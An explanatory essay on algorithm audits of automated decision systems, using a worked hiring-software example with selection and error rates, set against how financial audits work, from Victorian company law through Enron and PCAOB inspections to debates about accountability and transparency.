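# Algorithmic auditing: why automated decision systems came to be audited, and how this differs from financial auditing

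## Automated decision systems and the different things called an audit

An algorithm audit is a systematic examination of software that makes or influences decisions about people. The auditor checks the software against a stated question, claim or standard, usually looking for bias, error or breach of a rule. For example, a company hiring for a call centre might buy a program from a vendor to score job applicants. Applicants fill in an online form, and the program takes their answers (previous jobs, years of experience, the result of a short typing exercise) as inputs and calculates a score between 0 and 100. The company has set a threshold of 70, so a recruiter sees the names of everyone who scores 70 or above and seldom looks at the rest.

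The vendor used a statistical procedure, rather than anyone's judgement, to set how much each answer should count. It ran the procedure on the files of several thousand people who had worked in call centres, called the training data, to find which answers went with success in the job. The vendor had to define success by something the files recorded, and it chose a satisfactory rating from a supervisor after one year. That rating is the target variable, which is what the system was built to predict. If the vendor had chosen something else, such as staying for two years, the same applicants would have received different scores.

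An auditor often wants to know how the program treats a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex, race or age, on which the law forbids employers to discriminate. Scores can differ between groups even if the form does not ask about the trait, because other answers, such as a gap of a few years in employment, may be more common in one group than in another.

The program is an automated decision system, meaning software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends in a way that replaces or steers a human decision about people. It fits this definition even with a recruiter involved. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) includes both processes that make a decision directly and those that produce information on which a person wholly or partly relies. This is wider than the scope of the higher standards in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which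 apply only to decisions that are *solely* automated. The glossary of *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) also covers systems that either augment or replace human judgement, and gives credit scoring as an example. These systems typically use machine learning, but they don't have to. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) includes systems based on other "data-driven analysis", and a points table in a manager's spreadsheet would also qualify if recruiters followed it.

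### Selection rates and error rates

Suppose the company runs a trial before it relies on the program. It uses the program to score 300 applicants, 200 from group A and 100 from group B. It hires all of them regardless of score and waits a year for their supervisors' ratings.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off, satisfactory after a year | 80 | 24 |
| Above the cut-off, unsatisfactory after a year | 20 | 6 |
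| Below the cut-off, satisfactory after a year | 20 | 16 |
| Below the cut-off, unsatisfactory after a year | 80 | 54 |
| All applicants | 200 | 100 |
| **Selection rate** | 100 of 200 = 50% | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| **False positive rate** | 20 of 100 = 20% | 6 of 60 = 10% |
| **False negative rate** | 20 of 100 = 20% | 16 of 40 = 40% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, here a recommendation. Auditors call the lower rate divided by the higher the impact ratio, which here is 0.6. The false positive rate is the share the program had recommended among people who did badly in the job. The false negative rate is the share it had passed over among those who did well. The program passed over good workers from group B at twice the rate of good workers from group A.

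A single accuracy figure would not have shown the difference in the program's mistakes. The program correctly judged 160 of the 200 people in group A (80%) and 78 of the 100 in group B (78%). Its mistakes about group A were split evenly between undeserved recommendations and undeserved rejections, while most of its mistakes about group B were undeserved rejections.

Part of the gap in selection rates comes from the ratings. Half of group A did well in the job, compared with 40% of group B, so even a program with the same error rates for both groups would recommend a smaller share of B. With group A's error rates, the program would have recommended 44 people from group B: 32 of the 40 who did well and 12 of the 60 who did not. It recommended 30, and the difference in error rates accounts for the other 14. This analysis assumes the supervisors' ratings are accurate. If supervisors marked people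 in group B too harshly, the table would not show it, because a decision counts as a mistake only when it disagrees with the rating.

Moving the threshold changes every figure in the bottom three rows. If the company lowers it to 60, the program recommends more people, so it will tend to miss fewer good workers and let through more bad ones.

A false positive can help or hurt a person, depending on what the system predicts. A job applicant wrongly rated as suitable benefits, while a defendant whom a court's software wrongly marks as likely to reoffend may be jailed. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recounts the best-known finding of this kind, in which journalists at ProPublica found that a risk score sold by the company Northpointe falsely flagged Black defendants at higher rates than white ones.

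Few employers would run the trial that produced the table. In ordinary use, the company hires only from applicants above the cut-off and never learns how the others would have done. It can still calculate selection rates from the program's recommendations and each applicant's group. Calculating error rates also requires the missing outcomes, which an auditor has to get elsewhere or estimate.

### Three practices that share a word

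A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements that ends in a formal opinion on them. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa points out in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) that the company has to give the auditor its data, which makes the auditor's job much easier.

In social science, an audit study is a field experiment in which researchers send out matched applicants who differ in one trait, such as race, and see whether employers or landlords treat them differently. The employers and landlords don't know they are being studied.

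An algorithm audit examines an automated decision system. At the call centre, an auditor could submit pairs of invented applications, as a social scientist would, or ask the vendor for its records, as an accountant would.

Specialists disagree about how much of this range the term should cover, and the two definitions below are incompatible. Metaxa defines an AI audit as systematic probing of a system by an auditor who has no direct access to its internals and draws inferences from its outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for examining the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition.

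Most definitions of an algorithm audit require criteria to judge the system against but leave the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes AI auditing as systematic evaluation "relative to a set of predetermined criteria". *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a 2026 book on the subject that describes "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that attach to an AI system. In this broad sense, an algorithm audit is a systematic examination of an automated decision system against a stated question, claim or standard. Auditors may work with or without access to the system's internals, and before or after it goes into use.

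The yardstick also helps explain what separates an audit from plain research, a question that Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) raise in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* about Twitter, the social media platform researchers have studied most. They answer that an audit compares performance with expected behaviour as part of a wider effort to hold someone accountable. A scholar who works out how heavily the call-centre program weighs typing speed is doing research, but would be doing an audit if they set out to check the vendor's claim that men and women with equal skills get equal scores.

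### Who does the auditing

The auditee is the organisation whose system is being examined. In an internal audit, the auditee's own staff examine the system. In a commissioned audit, the auditee pays a contractor to do it. In an outside audit, the auditor has no contract with the auditee.

In 2018, news came out that Amazon had dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal audit found that it discriminated against women. Companies seldom publish what their internal auditors find, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, although those auditors tend to have the best access to the system. Diakopoulos suggests that when the team that made the product also does the checking, "evaluation" or "assurance" might be a better name than "audit".

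Two firms that screen job candidates, pymetrics and HireVue, have paid for audits, and their contractors used different methods. For pymetrics, the researchers Wilson and Mislove examined the code and tested the software on deliberately biased data. For HireVue, the consultancy ORCAA assessed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. ProPublica's work on the Northpointe score was an outside audit. Academics, campaign groups and law firms also carry out outside audits.

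Much of the literature numbers the three kinds of audit instead of naming them. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* and the paper by Hartmann and colleagues, first-party means internal, second-party means a contractor, and third-party means an auditor with no contractual tie to the auditee. Statutes and official rules often use "third-party" for the contractors these researchers call second-party. For example, US rules require independent "third-party" testing of children's products, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the manufacturer pays the laboratory. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for yearly independent audits, which *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) classes as second-party because the platforms hire the auditors.

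The researchers don't always keep to their own definitions either. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reserves "third-party" for auditors working without a contract, but a few paragraphs later says that New York City requires "third-party audits" of hiring software, even though somebody has to commission those audits.

Calling a study an audit can affect people's reputations. When pymetrics marketed the study by Wilson and Mislove as a "third-party audit", many members of the research community that had hosted the study objected in an open letter. Pymetrics had funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

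Other sources use these terms differently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies "third party" to ostensibly independent bodies engaged to carry out an audit, such as the non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. It keeps "external" for people with no employment or contractual tie to the audited organisation, and notes that by convention investigations by journalists and academics don't count as audits at all. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a second-party auditor can be a colleague from another team in the same organisation. On StandardsPortal, a website about product standards, the second party is the buyer or user, so the call-centre company would be the second party if it tested the program before buying it. Anyone who reads that a system has passed a "third-party audit" therefore still needs to find out who chose the auditor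 and who paid.

### Tests, benchmarks, inspections and certificates

The names for these activities are as unsettled as the names for the auditors. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) complains that people use auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, so the words risk losing their meaning. An impact assessment is a structured forecast of a system's effects, normally made before the system goes into use. Engineers and standards bodies have firmer definitions, most of which apply to the call centre with little difficulty.

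A test determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. For example, someone might feed 10,000 stored applications into the program, count the recommendations and report that the selection rate was 50% for men and 41% for women. The test is then complete, even though it doesn't establish whether a nine-point gap is too large or whether the stored applications resemble the ones the company receives.

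A benchmark is a standard test that makes the results of different programs comparable. For example, five vendors might run their programs on the same file of applications with known outcomes, and the programs would then be ranked by false negative rate. A company comparing the programs learns which did best on that file, but its own applicants may be quite different from the people in it.

The international standard that Carnahan and Phelps quote defines inspection as examining a product, process or installation and determining whether it conforms to requirements, sometimes by professional judgement. An inspector might visit the call centre to check that the program is the version in the contract and that the threshold is set at 70. The result generally holds only for the items examined, since another company may run the same program with the threshold at 85.

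An audit can draw on all of these. The standard defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process" for gathering records, statements of fact and other information and judging from them how far specified requirements have been met. The auditor of the call-centre program therefore starts with a requirement or a claim, perhaps the vendor's assurance that the program is equally good at spotting capable men and capable women. The relevant measure is the false negative rate, and the auditor has to decide which applicants to compute it for and how large a gap would contradict the claim. The auditor may also check simpler factual claims, such as how many files went into the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls confirming a specific claim verification and measuring a system's properties evaluation, and its audits include both.

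Certification comes after the evidence has been collected. Carnahan and Phelps treat tests, inspections and audits as ways of finding out whether requirements have been met, and the public statement that they have been as a separate step. That statement is a supplier's declaration of conformity if the vendor makes it about its own program, and a certificate if a body independent of both vendor and user makes it. The certifier may have to repeat some of the checks from time to time to keep the certificate valid. It would have good reason to do so for the call-centre program, since the vendor can retrain the program on new files and the company can move the threshold in an afternoon.

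## How a financial audit works

Financial auditing is the oldest and most heavily regulated of the three practices called "audits". It addresses a problem that arises when the owners of a business don't run it themselves. Shareholders in a large company can't watch the managers directly, so they depend on accounts that the managers prepare. Those managers may own shares, earn bonuses tied to profit or fear for their jobs, so they have reasons to make the company's results look better than they were. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the owners as principals and the managers as their agents.

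Investors who can't tell reliable accounts from unreliable ones will pay less for any company's shares, and lenders will charge more. This hurts honest managers too. A company can therefore gain by paying an outsider to check its figures, provided that investors trust the outsider.

### From British company law to the US securities acts

Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to appoint auditors and show shareholders a balance sheet. The auditors were often shareholders themselves and needed no training in accounts. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856. It later made audits compulsory for new limited-liability banks in 1879, the year after the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed with falsified balance sheets, and for all registered companies in 1900.

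The courts had to decide how thoroughly an auditor must check a company's accounts. At the Kingston Cotton Mill, a manager had exaggerated the stock of cotton and yarn for years, and the auditors had taken his word for the quantities. When the case reached the Court of Appeal in 1896, Lord Justice Lopes wrote that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and the court held that the auditors were not liable.

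After the crash of 1929, the US Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies offering securities to the public to publish financial statements certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could require companies listed on an exchange to provide audited accounts every year. At the 1933 hearings, Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, the head of New York's society of certified public accountants, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. The profession continued to supervise itself for most of the next seventy years.

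### What the managers assert

Take a company that makes laboratory supplies. At the end of the year its managers prepare a balance sheet, an income statement, a cash flow statement and pages of notes. They report sales of $40 million and a profit before tax of $10 million.

Every figure in the financial statements implies claims about the business, which auditors call assertions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, sorts them into five categories in its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*. "Existence or occurrence" means that the sales took place and the stock is in the warehouse. Completeness means that the managers have left nothing out, such as a supplier's unpaid bill. Valuation means that the amounts are right. For example, if nobody will buy last year's test kits, the company should have reduced their value in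 its accounts. The fourth category is that the company owns the assets it lists and owes the debts it lists, and the fifth is that it classifies and describes everything properly.

The assertion being tested determines where the auditor starts. To check that recorded sales took place, the auditor picks entries in the sales ledger and looks for the matching delivery records. Sales missing from the ledger can't be found by reading it, so to check that it is complete, the auditor picks delivery records and looks for the matching ledger entries.

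Whether a figure is right depends on the accounting standards. Suppose the company ships a $600,000 order on December 30 and the customer receives it on January 4. Under the standards on revenue, the sale belongs in the year when control of the goods passes to the customer, so the auditor has to read the contract. Most US companies follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and many other countries use international standards. Both leave room for judgement. For example, managers have to estimate how many customers will never pay, so two honest companies might report different profits on the same facts.

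### Where to look, and how large an error matters

Auditors can't check everything, so they begin by working out where a serious error is most likely. Textbooks express the reasoning as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance of giving a clean opinion on accounts that contain a serious error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, and control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%, the worst case. If the company's checks would miss half of all serious errors, the auditor's tests can miss no more than 10% of the errors that get past those checks. If the company's checks would miss only a fifth, the auditor's tests can miss up to 25%, so the auditor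 can do less work.

Auditors more often rate these risks as high, medium or low than as percentages. Under the PCAOB's rules, they need more evidence as the risk rises, but gathering more of the same poor evidence doesn't make up for its low quality.

A serious error here means a material one, large enough to change the decisions of someone relying on the statements. Auditors commonly start from 5% of pre-tax profit, which for the laboratory company is $500,000. This figure is a convention, not a legal requirement. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepted it as a first step but stated that relying exclusively on any such percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A smaller error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast or raises the managers' pay.

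*The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examines letters between companies and the SEC about such errors. In most of the cases, managers judged an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods. The managers were usually open about this. The SEC had questioned these cases, so they don't show how companies treat errors in general, but they do show that the 5% figure leaves much room for argument.

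### Controls, samples and letters to outsiders

Internal controls are a company's own procedures for preventing or catching mistakes. At the laboratory company, the billing software does not issue an invoice until the warehouse has recorded a shipment. The auditor might try to enter an invoice without a recorded shipment and find out which employees can override the block. If the control works, the auditor can check fewer invoices by hand. Many controls depend on computer-generated reports, and the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents audit firms, advises auditors to also test the controls over the data in those reports.

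Under the PCAOB's rules, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Asking staff is never enough on its own to support a conclusion. Watching them work also has limits, since it covers only the time of the visit and people may behave differently when observed.

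American auditors learned the value of outside evidence from McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose president had invented customers, sales and warehouses full of stock. The fraud came out in 1938, and about $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets turned out not to exist. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had checked the paperwork, but customary procedures did not then require them to visit the warehouses or write to the customers. The profession changed its rules the next year. An auditor now attends the stock count and commonly writes to a selection of customers to ask what they owe. The replies go straight to the auditor so nobody at the company can alter them.

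For large numbers of small items, auditors use sampling, which the PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as testing less than 100% of the items to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. An auditor may also pick out the largest or most suspicious invoices, but the error rate among those can't be projected onto the rest. In an earlier version of the sampling rules, the PCAOB justified accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm a wrong conclusion might do. Where software can test every invoice cheaply, sampling may be unnecessary.

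### A worked example: 200 invoices

Suppose the laboratory company issued 40,000 invoices during the year, each for about $1,000. The auditor picks 200 at random and compares them with the orders, price lists and delivery records. The ledger overstates four of them by $400 each. That makes $1,600 of error on $200,000 of invoices, or 0.8%. If the same rate holds across all $40 million of sales, the company has overstated them by $320,000.

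The whole amount goes into profit because the ledger entries did not change the company's costs. An error of 0.8% of sales is therefore 3.2% of profit. It is still below the $500,000 threshold, so it would not by itself prevent a clean opinion. The auditor would normally ask the managers to correct the four entries and find out how they came about.

But $320,000 is only an estimate, and the true error could be larger. *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, calls a sample representative if its results correspond, "at the stated risk level", to what the same checks would have found on every item. If the true error were exactly $500,000, 1,250 of the 40,000 invoices would be wrong, and a sample of 200 would contain about six of them on average. About one such sample in four would contain four or fewer, so an auditor who stopped here would be taking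 a considerable risk of passing a material error.

Auditors usually express this as an upper limit. With these 200 invoices, the auditor can be 95% confident that the overstatement is no more than about $720,000, which is above the $500,000 threshold. Suppose the auditor extends the sample to 800 invoices and finds 16 errors of $400 in total. The projection is still $320,000, but the upper limit falls to about $485,000, just under the threshold. (Both limits assume that every wrong invoice is wrong by $400.) A careful auditor would want a larger margin, since errors in the stock or the unpaid bills would count towards the same $500,000. No sample size removes the risk that the auditor checks a wrong invoice and misses the error.

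The auditor would still have to consider the error's effects. Correcting it lowers the profit by $320,000, to $9.68 million. If the managers receive a bonus for reaching $9.8 million, the error has raised their pay, and the SEC's staff would count that as a reason to treat the error as material.

### The opinion

At the end the auditor signs an opinion. Under PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditor can give an unqualified or "clean" opinion after concluding that the statements as a whole "are presented fairly, in all material respects", in conformity with the accounting rules. There are three alternatives. In a qualified opinion the auditor accepts the statements except for a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, as PCAOB's *AS 3105* defines it, the auditor states that they do not present the company's position fairly. In a disclaimer the auditor expresses no opinion. The choice depends on whether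 the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects:

| | Material, but confined to one area | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **The accounts are wrong** | Qualified: the company refuses to write off $900,000 of unsaleable stock | Adverse: the company has left out a large, heavily indebted subsidiary |
| **The evidence is missing** | Qualified: the auditor could not get into one overseas warehouse | Disclaimer: a fire destroyed most of the year's records |

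The SEC does not normally accept a listed company's annual accounts unless the auditor has given a clean opinion. Managers who disagree with their auditor therefore have a strong reason to give way before publication. As a result, nearly all listed companies receive a clean opinion, and readers of the accounts never see the corrections that make up much of an audit's effect.

A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance, which is a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. Accountants also offer a cheaper service called a review, which gives limited assurance. US companies use it for their quarterly figures. In a review, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for odd patterns, then reports having found nothing to suggest that the figures need material changes. The terms "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance" now also appear in opinions on algorithms.

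### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, received clean opinions from Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

Much of the trouble involved partnerships that Enron had set up to hold assets and debts. Under the rules of the time, Enron could leave a partnership out of its accounts if outside investors controlled the partnership and had put in at least 3% of its capital. Enron had in effect supplied part of the outsiders' 3% in a partnership called Chewco, so Chewco's debts belonged in Enron's accounts.

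Materiality also affected Andersen's decision to sign off on Enron's 1997 accounts. Andersen had found $51 million of errors, which Enron declined to correct. The errors were almost half of Enron's reported profit of $105 million that year. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later told Congress that the audit team had also compared the errors with "normalized" earnings, which left out that year's unusual losses. The errors were less than 8% of normalized earnings.

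In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. A partner who refused to approve Enron's accounts would have risked losing both sources of income. Nobody can show how much the money affected Andersen's judgement, but it was hard to defend an auditor that earned more from advising managers than from checking their work. Andersen staff also destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

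Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, disclosed a fraud of $3.8 billion. The act bars audit firms from selling certain other services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. Independent directors on the company's audit committee, rather than its managers, now hire the auditor, and the lead partner must leave the audit after five years. Chief executives personally certify the accounts. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the internal controls.

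The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced the audit profession's supervision of itself with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board writes the standards for auditing public companies, inspects the audit firms and can fine them. It gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies.

### What inspectors find

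The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. The accounts may still have been right. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* points out that inspectors choose audits largely by risk. The rate among all audits is therefore probably lower.

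In 2025, PCAOB inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found such deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% in 2024, according to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The combined rate was 8% for the "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), which audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Their rate was 12% in 2020, 26% in both 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

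George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that the firms improved so fast. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he notes that Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, and calculates that such a drop would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. Based on the recent trend, the combined rate would have been 14% to 17%. The dates of the four reports also span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed some of the inspectors' findings after firms objected, but admits that he is speculating about a confidential process.

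Other figures complicate his suspicion. The rate for small US firms outside the global networks also fell steeply, from 53% to 32%, although they have far less political influence. That could reflect better auditing, gentler inspection or a different choice of audits to inspect, and the published rates don't show which. Jha reports that the rate for non-US firms fell from 76% to 58% at those outside the global networks but rose from 24% to 26% at those belonging to them. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the worldwide share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding rose in 2025, continuing an increase since 2022.

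The PCAOB came close to abolition in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that penalties fell by half. In August 2026 the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. It still operates, however, and Prickett (2026), in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*,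 describes five new units in its enforcement division.

### The expectation gap

A clean opinion covers only a company's financial statements, so a company that accurately reports a disastrous year can deserve one. Many people nevertheless take a clean opinion to mean that the company is sound. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors undertake to do.

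KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's parent company on February 24, 2023, and the bank failed two weeks later. The parent company held bonds that had lost about $15 billion in value as interest rates rose, nearly as much as its shareholders' stake of about $16 billion. Accounting rules allowed it to keep the bonds on the balance sheet at cost because it said it would hold them until they matured, and it disclosed their market value. Depositors then withdrew their money, and the bank could no longer wait for the bonds to mature. US auditors must say so if they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year. KPMG gave no such warning, and critics argued that it should have.

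People also misunderstand the auditor's role in detecting fraud. An auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A competent audit may miss an employee's theft of $30,000 from the laboratory company, because the sum is far below the materiality threshold.

The New Zealand accounting scholar Brenda Porter argued in 1993 that the gap has three causes, although auditors sometimes blame all of it on the public's ignorance. The first is unreasonable expectations, such as wanting an auditor to guarantee that a bank will survive. The second is standards that require too little of auditors, which is the complaint of those who think KPMG should have drawn attention to the losses on the bonds. The third is auditors' failure to do what the standards already require, as in the Part I.A deficiencies. Michael Power, a British accounting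 scholar, goes further and argues that audits often provide reassurance rather than control.

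## Accountability: why automated decisions came to be audited

Financial audits help shareholders hold managers to account. Advocates of algorithm audits wanted similar accountability for organisations that make decisions with software. Mark Bovens defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

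For example, a minister reports to parliament, whose members question her and may force her to resign. A court, an audit office or a journalist can also be a forum. The consequence may be a fine or only bad publicity, and it need not come from the forum. Many ombudsmen can expose mismanagement but must leave it to parliament to act. Bovens thinks an actor that faces no possible consequences is merely providing information. He doesn't count transparency alone as accountability either, because an organisation can open its files without anyone in particular examining them.

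The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens traces the idea to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to declare what they possessed. Today the duty falls mostly on authorities, who must account to citizens. People also use "accountable" as praise, and *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this virtue from the mechanism of having to account to others. A vendor that calls its hiring software accountable may mean only that the vendor tries to behave well.

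### What goes wrong when software decides

Suppose the call centre turns down an applicant, who then complains to an employment tribunal. If a recruiter made the decision, the tribunal can ask him why. He may lie or misjudge his own motives, but the tribunal can compare his answers with his notes and with the people he hired. It can also order the company to pay compensation.

When a program rejects a job applicant, the recruiter can tell a tribunal only that the applicant scored, say, 64 and needed 70. The vendor chose what the program predicts, a statistical procedure set the weights, and the company set the threshold, so the vendor and the company can each point to a part they didn't decide when asked to justify the result. The vendor may also refuse to reveal the weights, and nobody can cross-examine a program. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) asks how anyone would judge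 a program's intent, which matters because some discrimination claims depend on intent. The tribunal can still punish the company, but it has little basis for deciding whether it should.

Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms in *How the machine thinks* (2016). The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. A vendor may fear that rivals will copy its program or that applicants will learn which answers to give. The second is technical illiteracy, since most applicants and judges couldn't read the code even if the vendor handed it over. The third is machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. A program that scores video interviews might combine thousands of measurements, and the engineers who built it could read every line of code and still not know why one person scored 64.

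A court order can overcome secrecy, and an expert can read code for people who can't. Neither helps much when even experts don't understand the result, but they can still run the program on many cases and study what it does.

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale separates real secrecy, such as a password, from legal secrecy, such as a contract that forbids employees to talk. Firms can also hide things by obfuscation, for example by answering a request for records with millions of pages. A review of the book points out that its title can refer to an aircraft's black box, which records what happens, or to an engineer's, a device whose workings are hidden. Pasquale objects that companies record people in great detail while people can't see what the companies do with the records.

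Pasquale also warns that nobody can investigate a subject if nothing is known about it. But outsiders usually know something about software. They may be able to submit an application and see the decision, even if everything in between is secret.

### The argument for auditing

The case for auditing automated decision systems can be set out in four steps:

1. Organisations have moved decisions about very large numbers of people into software.
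2. The people affected can't see the rule or compare their treatment with other people's.
3. Discrimination law often depends on differences between groups, which no individual's case reveals.
4. Someone therefore has to examine the system as a whole.

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2018) lists programs that sort résumés, allocate social services, set insurance terms, estimate the risk that someone will commit a crime and decide who sees housing advertisements. Widespread use of the same program can increase both the number of people harmed and the harm to each person. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced recruiter can try elsewhere, but if fifty employers use the same program, it may reject her at all of them for the same reason.

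Applicants would learn little by comparing notes. In the call centre's trial, the program recommended 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Suppose five applicants from each group happen to know one another. At those rates, the five from group B would do at least as well as the five from group A more than a third of the time. Even if all ten shared everything they knew, they could easily conclude that the program favours group B, or neither group.

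US law addressed how decisions affect groups before machine learning was used to make them. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. Census figures, which no applicant could have collected, showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school in 1960, compared with 12% of Black men. The court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade such a requirement unless it was related to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases of this kind low priority, but his order did not change the statute, and applicants can still bring their own lawsuits.

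Human decisions can be hard to explain too. A recruiter may not know why he distrusts an applicant, and no court can rerun his decision with a different name on the form. An auditor can run that test on a program thousands of times, so software is in one respect easier to examine than the person it replaces. This weakens the claim that software is uniquely unaccountable, but it strengthens the case for auditing it, because anyone allowed to test the program can collect the evidence.

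The argument leaves open who should do the examining. A regulator could do it, or a court could order it during a lawsuit. The argument also doesn't establish that an audit is enough or that other remedies are worse.

### Publishing the code

The simplest remedy for secrecy is to publish the program. Readers of the call-centre code could check whether it uses an applicant's sex, whether the threshold is really 70 and whether a programmer made an obvious mistake. Publishing a simple points table might settle most questions about it.

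Reading the source code settles fewer questions when a system uses machine learning. The code that trains a program may be ordinary, and everything of interest may be in the weights the program learned. Twitter published much of the code behind its recommendations in March 2023 but held back the trained models and the data. Even with the weights, a reader couldn't calculate the call centre's selection rates without knowing who applies. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* concludes that disclosing code is not enough to make transparency meaningful.

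In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that disclosure is often unnecessary as well as insufficient. It can also do harm. For example, a tax authority that published its program for choosing whom to inspect would help people cheat.

### Explaining each decision

A second possibility is to give every applicant a reason for the decision. Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to do this when they refuse credit. The call centre might tell an applicant that a 14-month gap in employment lowered her score from 73 to 64.

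If she was working for those 14 months, she can send in her payslips and ask for a new score. But she can't learn from the explanation whether people with gaps really do worse in the job, or whether the penalty falls mostly on women. The company could accurately explain every rejection and still be discriminating. Someone who collected several hundred explanations might find a pattern of discrimination, but they would be carrying out an audit.

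Explanations of a complicated model's decisions often come from a simpler model that approximates it, and the simpler model may be wrong about the case being explained. The German Marshall Fund thought such methods too unreliable for holding anyone to account.

### Building in guarantees

Kroll and his co-authors preferred to design software so that its owner could prove certain things about it. Before the call centre uses the program, the vendor publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters calculated from the program. The string doesn't reveal the program, but it would no longer match if the vendor changed the program. When the applicant gets her score, the vendor supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, given her answers, produces 64. The proof doesn't reveal the weights.

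The method provides what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, so the vendor can't secretly add points for the manager's nephew or change the rule after seeing who applied. An audit of last year's results or an explanation from the company can't give that certainty about a particular decision.

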